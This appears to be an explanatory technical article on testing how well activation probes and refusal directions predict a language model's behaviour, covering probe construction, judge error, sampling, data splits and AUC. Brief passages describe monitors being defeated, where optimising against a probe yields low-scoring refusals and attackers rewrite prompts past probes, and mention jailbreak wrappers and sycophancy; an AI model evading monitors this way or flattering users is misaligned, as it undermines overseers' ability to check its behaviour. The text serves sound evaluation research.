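# How well internal model signals predict behaviour: AUC, calibration and the failure of probes under optimisation

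## Internal signals and what they are meant to predict

An internal signal is a number computed from a language model's activations, the intermediate values the model produces while it processes text, to predict what the model will do. Researchers usually compute it with a probe, a small classifier they fit to stored activations without changing the model. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what the layers of a neural network contain. Interest has since moved to language models and safety, partly because probes cost little to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a second language model as a monitor can double the cost of serving a request, whereas a probe uses activations the model has already computed. Google DeepMind now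 runs such probes on Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

The Gemini probes classify the user's prompt, which already exists. To say that a signal predicts the model's own behaviour is a stronger claim, because the model has not yet replied. One example is a probe meant to predict whether a model will refuse a request. Refusal is easy to recognise, and researchers have studied it heavily. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a reply as an explicit refusal if any sentence in it has the assistant say that it cannot, will not or is not allowed to do the task. Warnings and disclaimers do not count, but a refusal sentence followed by the requested content does. The paper collects ten replies to each prompt, which is necessary because a model at its normal sampling settings may refuse the same prompt six times and answer it four times.

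How the refusal score is defined affects whether it predicts what the model does when sampled, and whether it still does so once someone optimises against it. The term "the refusal probe" can mean many different things.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of numbers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which takes linear projections of the vector as input and adds its result back to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. This sum is called the residual stream. Most probes take as input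 the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, which is the value of the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token $t$.

Layers also move information between tokens, but only forwards, so the activation at the tenth token doesn't depend on the eleventh. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into one number for each entry in its vocabulary, turns those numbers into probabilities and draws the next token. It then adds that token to the input and repeats the process. Only the draw is random, so the same prompt gives the same activations up to that point, apart from small numerical noise.

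Much of the field assumes that a property that matters to later layers lies along some direction in activation space, where a linear probe could find it. This is a reasonable guess because layers exchange information by linear projection and addition.

### Two ways to turn an activation into a score

The simpler method needs no training. Collect activations from prompts with the behaviour and prompts without it, average each group, and subtract:

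$$r = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad s(h) = \frac{r^{\top}h}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The score measures how far an activation lies along the difference-of-means direction $r$ (its projection onto $r$). The score has no natural zero and is not a probability.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made this method standard for refusal. They subtracted the average activation over 128 harmless instructions from the average over 128 harmful ones, which gave a candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position after the instruction. They kept the vector that best suppressed refusal when removed from the activations and induced it when added. The two groups of instructions differ in harmfulness, which is not quite the same as refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead subtracts the average over prompts the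 model did not refuse from the average over prompts it did. Both vectors are called the "refusal direction", but they are not necessarily the same.

The other common signal is a logistic-regression probe:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A probe gives an activation $h$ the score $z = w^{\top}h + b$, and a score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half. Fitting chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that make the training labels most likely. It usually includes a penalty on large weights, because an activation has thousands of entries and the training set may hold only a few hundred examples. Fitting does not guarantee that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), four probes for unsafe prompts, used at the default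 threshold of zero, flagged between 29% and 42% of benign requests that sounded dangerous.

A fitted probe also supplies a direction, its weight vector. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of rescaling every activation entry to unit spread before fitting. After this rescaling, the weight vector points in the wrong direction in the model's own coordinates unless each weight is divided by the spread of its entry.

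The two methods can give different directions even on clean data, as *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains. Suppose that refusal shifts activations along the first of two axes, so $r = (1, 0)$, and that topic, which is unrelated to refusal here, spreads them widely along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Difference of means returns $(1, 0)$, which overlaps with the topic direction, so topic affects every score. A classifier trained only to separate the groups does better by using a direction less sensitive to topic. With a background variance of 1 in all directions and an extra variance of 9 along the topic direction, the best linear separator for normally distributed groups points along $(0.68, -0.43)$, almost at right angles to topic. It ranks cases better as long as the data resemble the training data, but it no longer points along the shift that refusal produces. Marks and Tegmark make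 the same correction without fitting a classifier, by multiplying $r$ by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared logistic regression with difference of means on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using test data unlike the training data. Logistic regression was best at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while difference of means did better on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim).

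### Layer, token position and pooling

A 32-layer model reading a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations, one per layer for each token, and a probe's designer has to choose which to use. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer by cross-validation, which selected layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations in the same model. The choice of layer also changes what a probe's score is likely to track. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) converted the intermediate activations of a 28-block Qwen model directly into word predictions, using 17 saved replies that contained a refusal. The word "sorry" was the top prediction in none of the replies at block 18 and in all 17 by block 23. A probe on a very late layer may therefore pick up little more than the next word.

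Trying every layer and reporting the best one inflates the result if the same data are used to choose the layer and to measure its performance. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training folds. Miao and colleagues appear to use one cross-validation for both steps, so their figures are probably slightly too high, though the effect should be small because the scores are so close to the maximum.

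How well an internal signal predicts refusal depends partly on the token at which it is read. Chat models wrap each request in a template, a fixed string of tokens that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Miao and colleagues compared the end of the user's turn with the last template token, immediately before the reply. The later position gave a higher AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused request scores above a randomly chosen answered one. The AUC rose from 0.988 to 0.998 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.981 to 0.990 on Qwen3-8B.

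Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, suggest that scores from the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template carry different information. They treat a score as a mixture of a judgment (how harmful the request is) and a plan (how likely this model is to refuse it). Across 15 models, scores from the last instruction token were largely unrelated to the individual model's decision after controlling for how often other models refused the same request, while scores from the last template token followed each model's own decision.

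The earlier position reaches 0.988 for refusal mostly, it seems, because harm and refusal nearly coincide in the data. Miao and colleagues drew half their requests from harmful prompts and half from benign ones, and in the neutral wording Llama-3.1-8B refused all the harmful requests and 17% of the benign ones. A score of 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every benign one would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.93, counting ties as one half, even though it contains no information about the model.

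A signal can also use many tokens, which requires a pooling rule to combine their scores. Let $u_t$ be the probe's score at token $t$ of a text with $n$ tokens.

| Pooling | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | $u_n$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t u_t$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t u_t$ |
| Moving average | $\max_t e_t$, where $e_t = \alpha u_t + (1-\alpha)e_{t-1}$ and $e_0 = 0$ |
| Attention | $\sum_t a_t u_t$, with weights $a_t$ that sum to 1 and come from a second trained vector |

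If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.05, close to what it would be without the passage. The maximum is 5, but one stray token scoring 5 would produce the same value. A moving average with $\alpha = 0.5$, the setting Kramár and colleagues use, peaks at almost 5 for the passage and 2.5 for the stray token. Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised too many false alarms on long prompts, so they replaced its weighted average with a maximum.

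The best pooling rule depends on where in the text the evidence appears. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on unfamiliar data, mean pooling did better than the last token at detecting high-stakes situations (0.774 against 0.687 with logistic regression), because the stakes emerge from a whole conversation. The last token did better for sycophancy, because the replies in that data followed a template and differed only in the final words.

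### Before, during and after the reply

A score computed before the reply begins has one value per prompt. If the model refuses a borderline request in six of ten samples, the score is identical for all ten, so no probe at that position can distinguish the refusals from the answers. At best, the score predicts the behaviour rate, which is the share of samples that show the behaviour. It is also the only kind of score that can be used to stop a reply before any of it appears.

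Even a good score at this point may have a narrow basis. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the direction of a late-layer refusal probe on Qwen3-1.7B corresponded to the opening words of the model's stock refusal, a sentence about its knowledge cutoff. The paper calls such an opener "a propensity, not a guarantee", since a model can begin a refusal and still answer.

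During the reply, the activations also reflect the tokens sampled so far, so scores can differ between samples from the same prompt. The scores can also become much more predictive. *Why2Speak*, which studies models that decide whether to act or abstain, compared probes with a classifier that was given only the input text. The probes were only modestly better before the model wrote out its reasoning, but far better afterwards. Part of any such gain comes from the visible text, since a reply that has already begun "I'm sorry, but" can be recognised as a refusal without a probe.

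A score pooled over the finished reply labels what the model has already done. This can be useful for auditing or sorting replies, but high accuracy is little evidence that the signal can predict behaviour in advance. Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy probes produce scores of this type, from existing replies in the dataset's wording rather than the model's own.

### Prediction, steering and optimisation

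Using a signal for prediction does not change the model. Someone computes the score, compares it with a threshold and may then block the request or send it to a check that needs more resources. To support this use, the scores need to agree with the model's sampled behaviour.

Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it runs, $h' = h + \alpha r$. Arditi and colleagues made chat models refuse harmless requests this way, including a request for the health benefits of yoga. A direction's success at steering has to be tested separately from its success at prediction. Miao and colleagues' probe on Qwen3-8B had an AUC of 0.990, but adding its direction to the activations raised refusals of benign requests only from 6.25% to 8.85%, exactly the same rise as a random direction produced. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals rose from 17.19% to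 23.96% with the refusal direction and fell to 15.63% with a random one.

Successful steering also doesn't identify one direction as the real one. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built eleven directions from different kinds of refusal. Typical cosine similarities between them were only 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction), yet steering along any of them raised refusals of both harmful and benign requests, in much the same proportion whichever direction was used.

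In the remaining use, the score becomes a target. A developer who wants fewer needless refusals could sample sixteen replies and keep the one with the lowest refusal score. This requires a score computed on the reply, since a score computed beforehand would be the same for all sixteen. The developer could also fine-tune the model with the score as a penalty. Both procedures reward low scores, but a reply can score low without answering the request. For example, a refusal in wording absent from the probe's training data may also score low. When optimising a score makes it stop predicting the behaviour, the result is called Goodhart failure.

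Users can also put pressure on a probe by rewriting their prompts until one gets them a forbidden answer. Kramár and colleagues report that their improved probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt in this way. Fine-tuning causes a separate problem because it changes the activations, so a probe fitted to the old model is then used on a different one.

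## Building the test set from sampled behaviour

Testing whether a signal predicts what a model will do requires a record of what the model did. The labels that come with prompts are not enough, because whether a model refuses a request marked as harmful depends on the model, its sampling settings and the rule for counting a reply as a refusal. The tester has to define the behaviour, fix the settings and draw several outputs per prompt. A judge (a person, a rule or another model) labels each output, and someone checks a sample of those labels by hand. A prompt's behaviour rate is the share of its outputs labelled as showing the behaviour.

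### Definition and settings

The labelling rule has to cover every sampled output. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied six behaviours in four open models that reason in text before answering. For three multiple-choice behaviours, they used a pattern match to find the letter of the final answer. For prompt injection, where the data given to the model contain a hidden instruction, they searched the output for a string that shows the model followed it. The sycophancy prompts were Reddit posts by people whom most readers judged to be in the wrong, so siding with the writer counted as sycophantic. Refusal has no comparable marker, so they used a judge model supplied with the benchmark.

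Some outputs fit no category, such as a reply in a sycophancy test that gives no verdict. A tester should report how many there are and which prompts produce them, because dropping them shifts the measured rate if replies with one outcome tend to be longer and hit the length limit more often. The effect can also be negligible. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a small Qwen model solved maths problems. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut the share of truncated outputs from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set of problems classed as hard changed no more than it did between two runs with the same limit.

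Outputs for the test set should be sampled with the same system prompt, length limit and temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) as in the intended use. Many studies use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. This gives only one output per prompt, so it can't be used to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) treats the greedy result, the majority answer among several samples, success in at least one sample and the success rate as different targets for a probe. If a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, the probability that most of five samples are refusals is 0.16, while the probability that at least one is a refusal is 0.83. The choice of target also affects a probe's AUC. On maths problems, a linear probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUC of 0.68 for greedy success and 0.85 for the majority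 of five, whereas the figures for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were 0.84 and 0.76.

The measurement must not change the behaviour either. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, insert a short sequence of trained vectors into the prompt and read the model's attention to it. On 7.5% of prompts, the insertion changed whether the model refused, so they generated all the labelled outputs without it. An ordinary probe doesn't have this problem because it only reads activations.

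### Resampling after each sentence of reasoning

Kortukov and colleagues drew 10 responses per prompt at temperature 1.0. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some responses but not in others. With only one response per prompt, the labels for these prompts would have depended on chance. Leaving these prompts out would make the test easier but remove the cases where a prediction is most useful.

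They then traced how the rate changes as the model reasons:

1. Split each of the 10 responses into sentences.
2. Cut the response after sentence $k$ and give the model the prompt plus everything up to that point.
3. Sample 10 continuations to the end and label each one.
4. Record the share with the behaviour as the label for that point, and repeat for every $k$.

This gives a label for the model's state partway through a response, and a probe can be trained to predict that label from the activation at the end of sentence $k$. Such probes identified the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy.

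In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied with a harmful request 70% of the time after an opening sentence that began with "Okay" and 40% of the time after one that began with "Alright". That difference would be only 1.4 standard errors with 10 continuations per opening, but the paper's appendix lists 30 for this model, which makes it about 2.4. Because the researchers picked out this one example, it is better evidence that small changes in wording can matter than of how often they do.

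The procedure takes a lot of compute. If responses average 40 sentences, 100 prompts require 400,000 continuations, whereas estimating only the prompt-level rates requires 1,000 outputs. Kortukov and colleagues report running times of 4 to 40 hours for each combination of model and behaviour, on one to four A100 GPUs.

### Checking the judge

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of outputs with the behaviour that the judge labels correctly, and specificity $q_0$ is the same share for outputs without it. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge will report on average

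$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. If a model refuses 5% of requests, this judge reports a refusal rate of 33%, and most of the refusals it reports are false. The second equation recovers the 5% if the tester knows $q_1$ and $q_0$ from hand-labelled outputs. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 such outputs give a 95% confidence interval narrower than 0.1 when the judge reports 30%. This case is favourable because the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. At a reported rate of 50%, their formula gives an interval about 0.21 wide for the same 200 labels.

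The choice of outputs for the hand check can also distort the estimate of the judge's sensitivity. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 1,000 outputs. A checker reviews all 50 and finds that 40 were flagged correctly, then reviews 50 of the 950 unflagged outputs and finds one missed case. Among the reviewed outputs, the judge caught 40 of 41 cases, a sensitivity of 0.98. But the missed case represents about 19 among the 950, so the sensitivity is closer to 40 out of 59, or 0.68. The checker should not see the probe's scores.

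The correction fixes only an average, but testing a probe requires accurate individual labels. Random labelling errors pull the AUC towards 0.5, while errors that the judge and the probe share can raise it. For example, if the judge counts every reply containing "sorry" as a refusal, a late-layer probe that detects the coming "sorry" will look better than it is. Judge errors also make some prompts look mixed when they aren't. With a specificity of 0.98, a prompt that the model never refuses has an 18% chance of at least one "refusal" label in 10 samples, so some of the mixed refusal prompts in Kortukov and colleagues' data may result from judge errors.

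Reading individual labels catches other mistakes. In one example in that paper's appendix, the reply says the Reddit writer is in the wrong, but the caption labels it sycophantic, which is the opposite of the paper's rule. The mistake may be only in the caption, but the same mistake in the labelling code would turn an AUC of 0.9 into 0.1. The paper's refusal labels are also easy to misread, because a 1 means the model complied.

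Comparing two judges shows roughly how much the labels depend on the choice of judge. Luo and colleagues put 100 harmful requests into jailbreak wrappers, text meant to get past a model's refusals, and had two models judge the replies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 labelled 27 replies harmful, and Qwen3-14B labelled 14 of those 27 harmful and no others. The judges agreed on 87 replies, but two unrelated judges with the same totals would agree on about 67, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61. A third judge labelled about 30% of word-for-word refusals as successful attacks, and Luo and colleagues excluded it from their statistical tests. They had no blinded human audit, so it is unclear which count is closer to the truth. Mishra and colleagues, who identified refusals by string matching, did audit their labels.

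An audit of a judge on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's accuracy as $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, $J$ was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, and the confidence interval for Gemma included zero. The correction for judge error divides by $J$, so a small $J$ magnifies any error in the estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the more accurate model appear worse, with an interval that excluded zero. Fine-tuning can change how a model phrases its replies, so it is safer to repeat the audit on the fine-tuned model.

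### How far to trust ten samples

Even with a perfect judge, the behaviour rate is an estimate. With $k$ independent samples and a true rate $p$, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}},$$

which for $k = 10$ and $p = 0.5$ is 0.16. A measured rate of 0.5 could easily come from a true rate of 0.35 or 0.65.

Rare behaviours are harder to detect by sampling. If the true rate is 1%, all 10 samples will miss the behaviour with probability $0.99^{10}$, about 90%. It takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A prompt with no cases in 10 samples may still have a substantial rate, since a behaviour with a true rate of 26% will be absent from 10 samples 5% of the time. Chakma and colleagues found this in practice. Of 218 maths problems that earned their model no reward in at least one of five training runs, the model solved 116 at least once when they later drew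 128 samples per problem.

Turning rates into yes-or-no labels adds instability near the threshold. Chakma and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. They labelled the problems twice and measured agreement as the number labelled hard both times divided by the number labelled hard at least once. With 8 to 16 samples per problem, agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73, and they project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 samples. These figures depend on how many problems lie near the threshold, so they do not apply directly to refusals. A test that keeps the counts, such as six refusals in 10, does not need a threshold.

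It is better to pool the samples from all runs of one model and calculate a single rate than to reduce each run to a yes or no. With yes-or-no results, the test set depends heavily on the rule used to combine them. From the same 292 candidate problems, Chakma and colleagues kept 74 when they dropped every problem that went unrewarded in at least one of five training runs, and 228 when they dropped only those unrewarded in all five.

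### More prompts or more samples per prompt

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variance in a test: differences between prompts, $\sigma_b^2$, and differences between samples from the same prompt, $\sigma_w^2$. With $n$ prompts and $k$ samples of each, the average behaviour rate has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}.$$

Extra samples per prompt reduce only the second term, while extra prompts reduce both. With a fixed total of $nk$ outputs, taking one sample from each of many prompts therefore gives the most precise average. But one sample gives a poor estimate of a prompt's own rate, which is what a probe has to predict. The table shows the trade-off for 1,000 outputs if true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its last column gives the correlation between the measured rates and a perfect score, which would equal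 each prompt's true rate.

| Prompts × samples | Standard error of the average rate | Correlation for a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.016 | 0.58 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.032 | 0.91 |
| 20 × 50 | 0.066 | 0.98 |

With one sample per prompt, you can't tell whether a correlation of 0.5 comes from an almost perfect signal or from a mediocre signal on a model that behaves less randomly than assumed. With a fixed total of 1,000 samples, going from 10 samples per prompt to 50 improves the correlation only slightly and leaves just 20 prompts.

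Published advice conflicts on whether to add more questions or more responses per question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to differences between questions, and recommends using all the available questions before adding anything else. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, for a fixed total, as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items. That study is about detecting a difference between two models, and Wang's measurements suggest why this might matter. When two models answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, leaving mostly random variation between samples. Repeated sampling is therefore more useful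 for comparing a model's behaviour on a fixed set of prompts before and after fine-tuning than for estimating one model's average.

For most tests of a probe, about 10 samples per prompt, on as many prompts as the budget allows, seems a reasonable start. Lugoloobi and colleagues drew 50 samples per prompt from small models but only 5 from the larger gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model. On one set of competition problems, their linear probes had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the measured success rates of two Qwen models and between 0.40 and 0.58 with those of gpt-oss-20b. Some of that gap may come from the noisier labels that 5 samples give. If a tester later uses the results to pick prompts for closer study, such as those with no refusals in 10 samples, they need fresh samples to estimate the refusal rates of those prompts, because the selection biases the original estimates.

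### Splitting the data

All outputs from one prompt belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. A score taken before the reply is identical for all 10 samples, so if seven are in the training set, the probe has already been trained on the test activation, with labels that roughly indicate the prompt's rate. Sentence-level labels also need to be split by prompt. Kortukov and colleagues train on one set of 100 prompts and test on another, though the thousands of labelled sentences in the test set still come from only 100 requests.

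Rewrites of a prompt leak information between training and test data in much the same way. Luo and colleagues split the original prompts before making paraphrases, translations and encoded versions. In cross-validation, which divides the data into folds and tests on each in turn, they kept every version of a request in the same fold. Rewrites should also cover both classes. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, in base64 for example, their score separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, but a simple count-based measure of character variety separated them almost perfectly. When they encoded both classes, the score's AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52.

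Shared prompts also affect the error bars. Luo and colleagues had 23 results for different models and attacks, all from one pool of 200 requests, and estimated that these carried as much information as about 2.5 independent results. In another of their analyses, grouping by source prompt barely changed the confidence intervals, so the size of the effect has to be estimated for each analysis.

The layer, the token position and the strength of the penalty on large weights all have to be chosen without the test data. Lugoloobi and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data for these choices and used the test set once. With 28 layers, five positions and eight penalty strengths, there are 1,120 candidate probes. If all of them were useless and independent of one another, the best would still be likely to reach an AUC of roughly 0.75 on a test set of 30 refusals and 30 answers. Real candidates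 are highly correlated, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. Where data are too scarce for a separate validation set, nested cross-validation repeats the choice inside each set of training folds. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure is a useful check, since the AUC should then average 0.5. Luo and colleagues got 0.497 with a spread of 0.072, so an AUC of 0.6 would have been weak evidence of a real signal in their data.

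Even a clean split by prompt can give far too high an AUC if the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes to detect malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. In five-fold cross-validation, the AUC was above 0.99 for all four language models. Fomin then held out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the others and pooled the predictions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across the four models, ordinary cross-validation overstated the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The two procedures differ in whether the probe has trained on other prompts from the dataset it is tested on. Both use many datasets, although Luo and colleagues cite the work as a result about "single source splits".

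Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a probe can predict the label on these by identifying the dataset. A classifier using the same activations identified the correct dataset 89% of the time. This shortcut can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell on datasets with both classes, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify datasets, failed to close the gap.

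Some of the fall may come from pooling. A different probe scores each held-out dataset, and if one probe's scores are generally higher than another's, the pooled AUC drops even when the ranking within each dataset is good. The held-out sets must also be separate, so Fomin merged two datasets that used the same system prompts.

Fomin's labels describe the prompt, so the gap may be larger or smaller for labels sampled from a model's behaviour. A refusal test could follow the same design, using several datasets that each contain both refused and answered prompts. The tester could then calculate an AUC within each held-out dataset, so that neither the dataset's identity nor differences in scale between probes can affect the ranking.

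## Measuring ranking with AUC

A probe that predicts refusal should score refused requests above answered ones. AUC measures how often it does. Draw one output with the behaviour and one without, and call their scores $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

A score unrelated to the behaviour has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

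Suppose a probe scores three refused requests at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five answered requests at 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 15 pairs of one refused and one answered request. The refused request at 0.9 outscores all five answered ones, the one at 0.7 outscores four and the one at 0.4 outscores three, so the AUC is 12/15, or 0.80.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Bajwa and Poesio chose it partly because logistic-regression scores centre on zero and difference-of-means scores do not, so no single threshold would suit both. However, AUC cannot show whether a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of refusal, or whether fine-tuning has raised every score by the same amount.

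An AUC also depends on which two groups are compared. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted an error in an earlier step. Their probes separated contexts with an error from clean ones with an AUC above 0.98 in all five model variants. Among the contexts with an error, the same probes had an AUC of only 0.47 to 0.53 for predicting the model's later behaviour, measured by whether the error spoiled the final answer.

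### The ROC curve

To turn a score into an alarm, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every output that reaches it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the behaviour and also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The method goes back to the analysis of radar systems in the 1940s, according to *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020). The eight scores above give these points:

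| Threshold | Refusals flagged | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |

The curve's height is 1/3 over the first fifth of the horizontal axis, 2/3 over the second fifth and 1 over the rest. The area under it is 0.80, which matches the pair count and gives the measure its name, "area under the curve".

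An AUC well below 0.5 means that the score ranks cases backwards. Goel and colleagues found an example with Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode. They expected the model's uncertainty about the next token to peak higher when the context contained an error, but it tended to peak lower, which gave an AUC of 0.308. Reversing the score's sign would raise the AUC to 0.692. The tester has to choose the sign on the training data, though. Flipping every score whose test AUC falls below 0.5 would give useless scores an average AUC of about 0.56 on a test set of 30 refusals and 30 answers.

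### Confidence intervals

The usual formulas for the uncertainty of an AUC, including DeLong's test, assume independent cases. Ten outputs from one prompt are not independent. Medical imaging has the same problem when each patient supplies several images, and *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) deals with it by resampling whole patients. The equivalent for a probe is to resample whole prompts:

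1. Draw prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Keep every sampled output of each prompt, and include a prompt twice if the draw picked it twice.
3. Compute the AUC.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

Resampling whole problems can give a much wider interval for the AUC than treating attempts as independent. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested a probe that reads the first four tokens of a model's reasoning and predicts whether the solution will be correct. With 8 attempts at each of 128 maths problems, the AUC was 0.849, and resampling whole problems gave an interval from 0.735 to 0.919, a width of 0.18. If the 1,024 attempts were independent and about 7% failed, as in the full data, the interval would be only about 0.11 wide.

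The procedure can fail when the behaviour is rare. If only 3 prompts in 100 produce the behaviour, about 5% of the draws will contain no case of it, and the AUC is then zero divided by zero. Setting it to 0.5 by convention lowers the bottom of the interval for no good reason. Collecting more prompts that produce the behaviour is a better solution.

To compare two scores, the tester should compute both AUCs on the same draws and take the interval of their difference. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) does this for predictors of whether an AI agent will fail its task. These intervals are computed for a fixed probe, so they do not include the variation from retraining it on other prompts.

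### The ceiling that random behaviour sets

A model that refuses a prompt six times in ten puts a limit on the AUC of any score computed before the reply. Suppose a model refuses half of the prompts with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and a score equals each prompt's true rate. The tester draws one output per prompt, so 80% of the refusals come from high-rate prompts and 80% of the answers come from low-rate ones. A random pair of a refusal and an answer then falls into one of four groups:

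| Refusal from | Answer from | Share of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-rate prompt | Low-rate prompt | 0.64 | 1 |
| High-rate prompt | High-rate prompt | 0.16 | 1/2 |
| Low-rate prompt | Low-rate prompt | 0.16 | 1/2 |
| Low-rate prompt | High-rate prompt | 0.04 | 0 |

The AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, even though the score contains everything that can be known in advance. Ranking cases by their true probability always gives the highest attainable AUC, a known result that *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) restates. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the maximum is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe with an AUC of 0.78 would therefore be close to the best possible on either set of prompts. The same AUC would be mediocre for a model that always responds to a given prompt in the same way, because the maximum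 is then 1.

In practice the true rates are unknown, so the tester has to estimate the ceiling. Any score computed from the rows of a table must give identical rows the same value, even if their labels differ. Deng (2026) proves in *When Identical Rows Disagree* that ranking the groups of identical rows by their observed rate of positive labels gives the highest AUC any such score can reach on that table. If a score uses only the prompt, outputs sampled from the same prompt count as identical rows.

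This figure is too high when there are few samples per prompt, because it treats sampling luck as predictable. If the true rates are evenly spread, it is about 0.90 with 4 samples per prompt, 0.86 with 10 and 0.84 with 50. With one sample per prompt it is always 1. Scoring each output by the rate among the prompt's other outputs instead tends to give too low a figure, because those rates are noisy. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues computed both figures for agents on tau2-bench, a test of tool use in settings such as retail and telecoms, with about four runs per task. The median over 18 combinations of model, domain and configuration was 0.954 with the scored run included and 0.855 with it left out. The real ceiling is probably between the two, and a gap that wide is a good reason to draw more than four samples.

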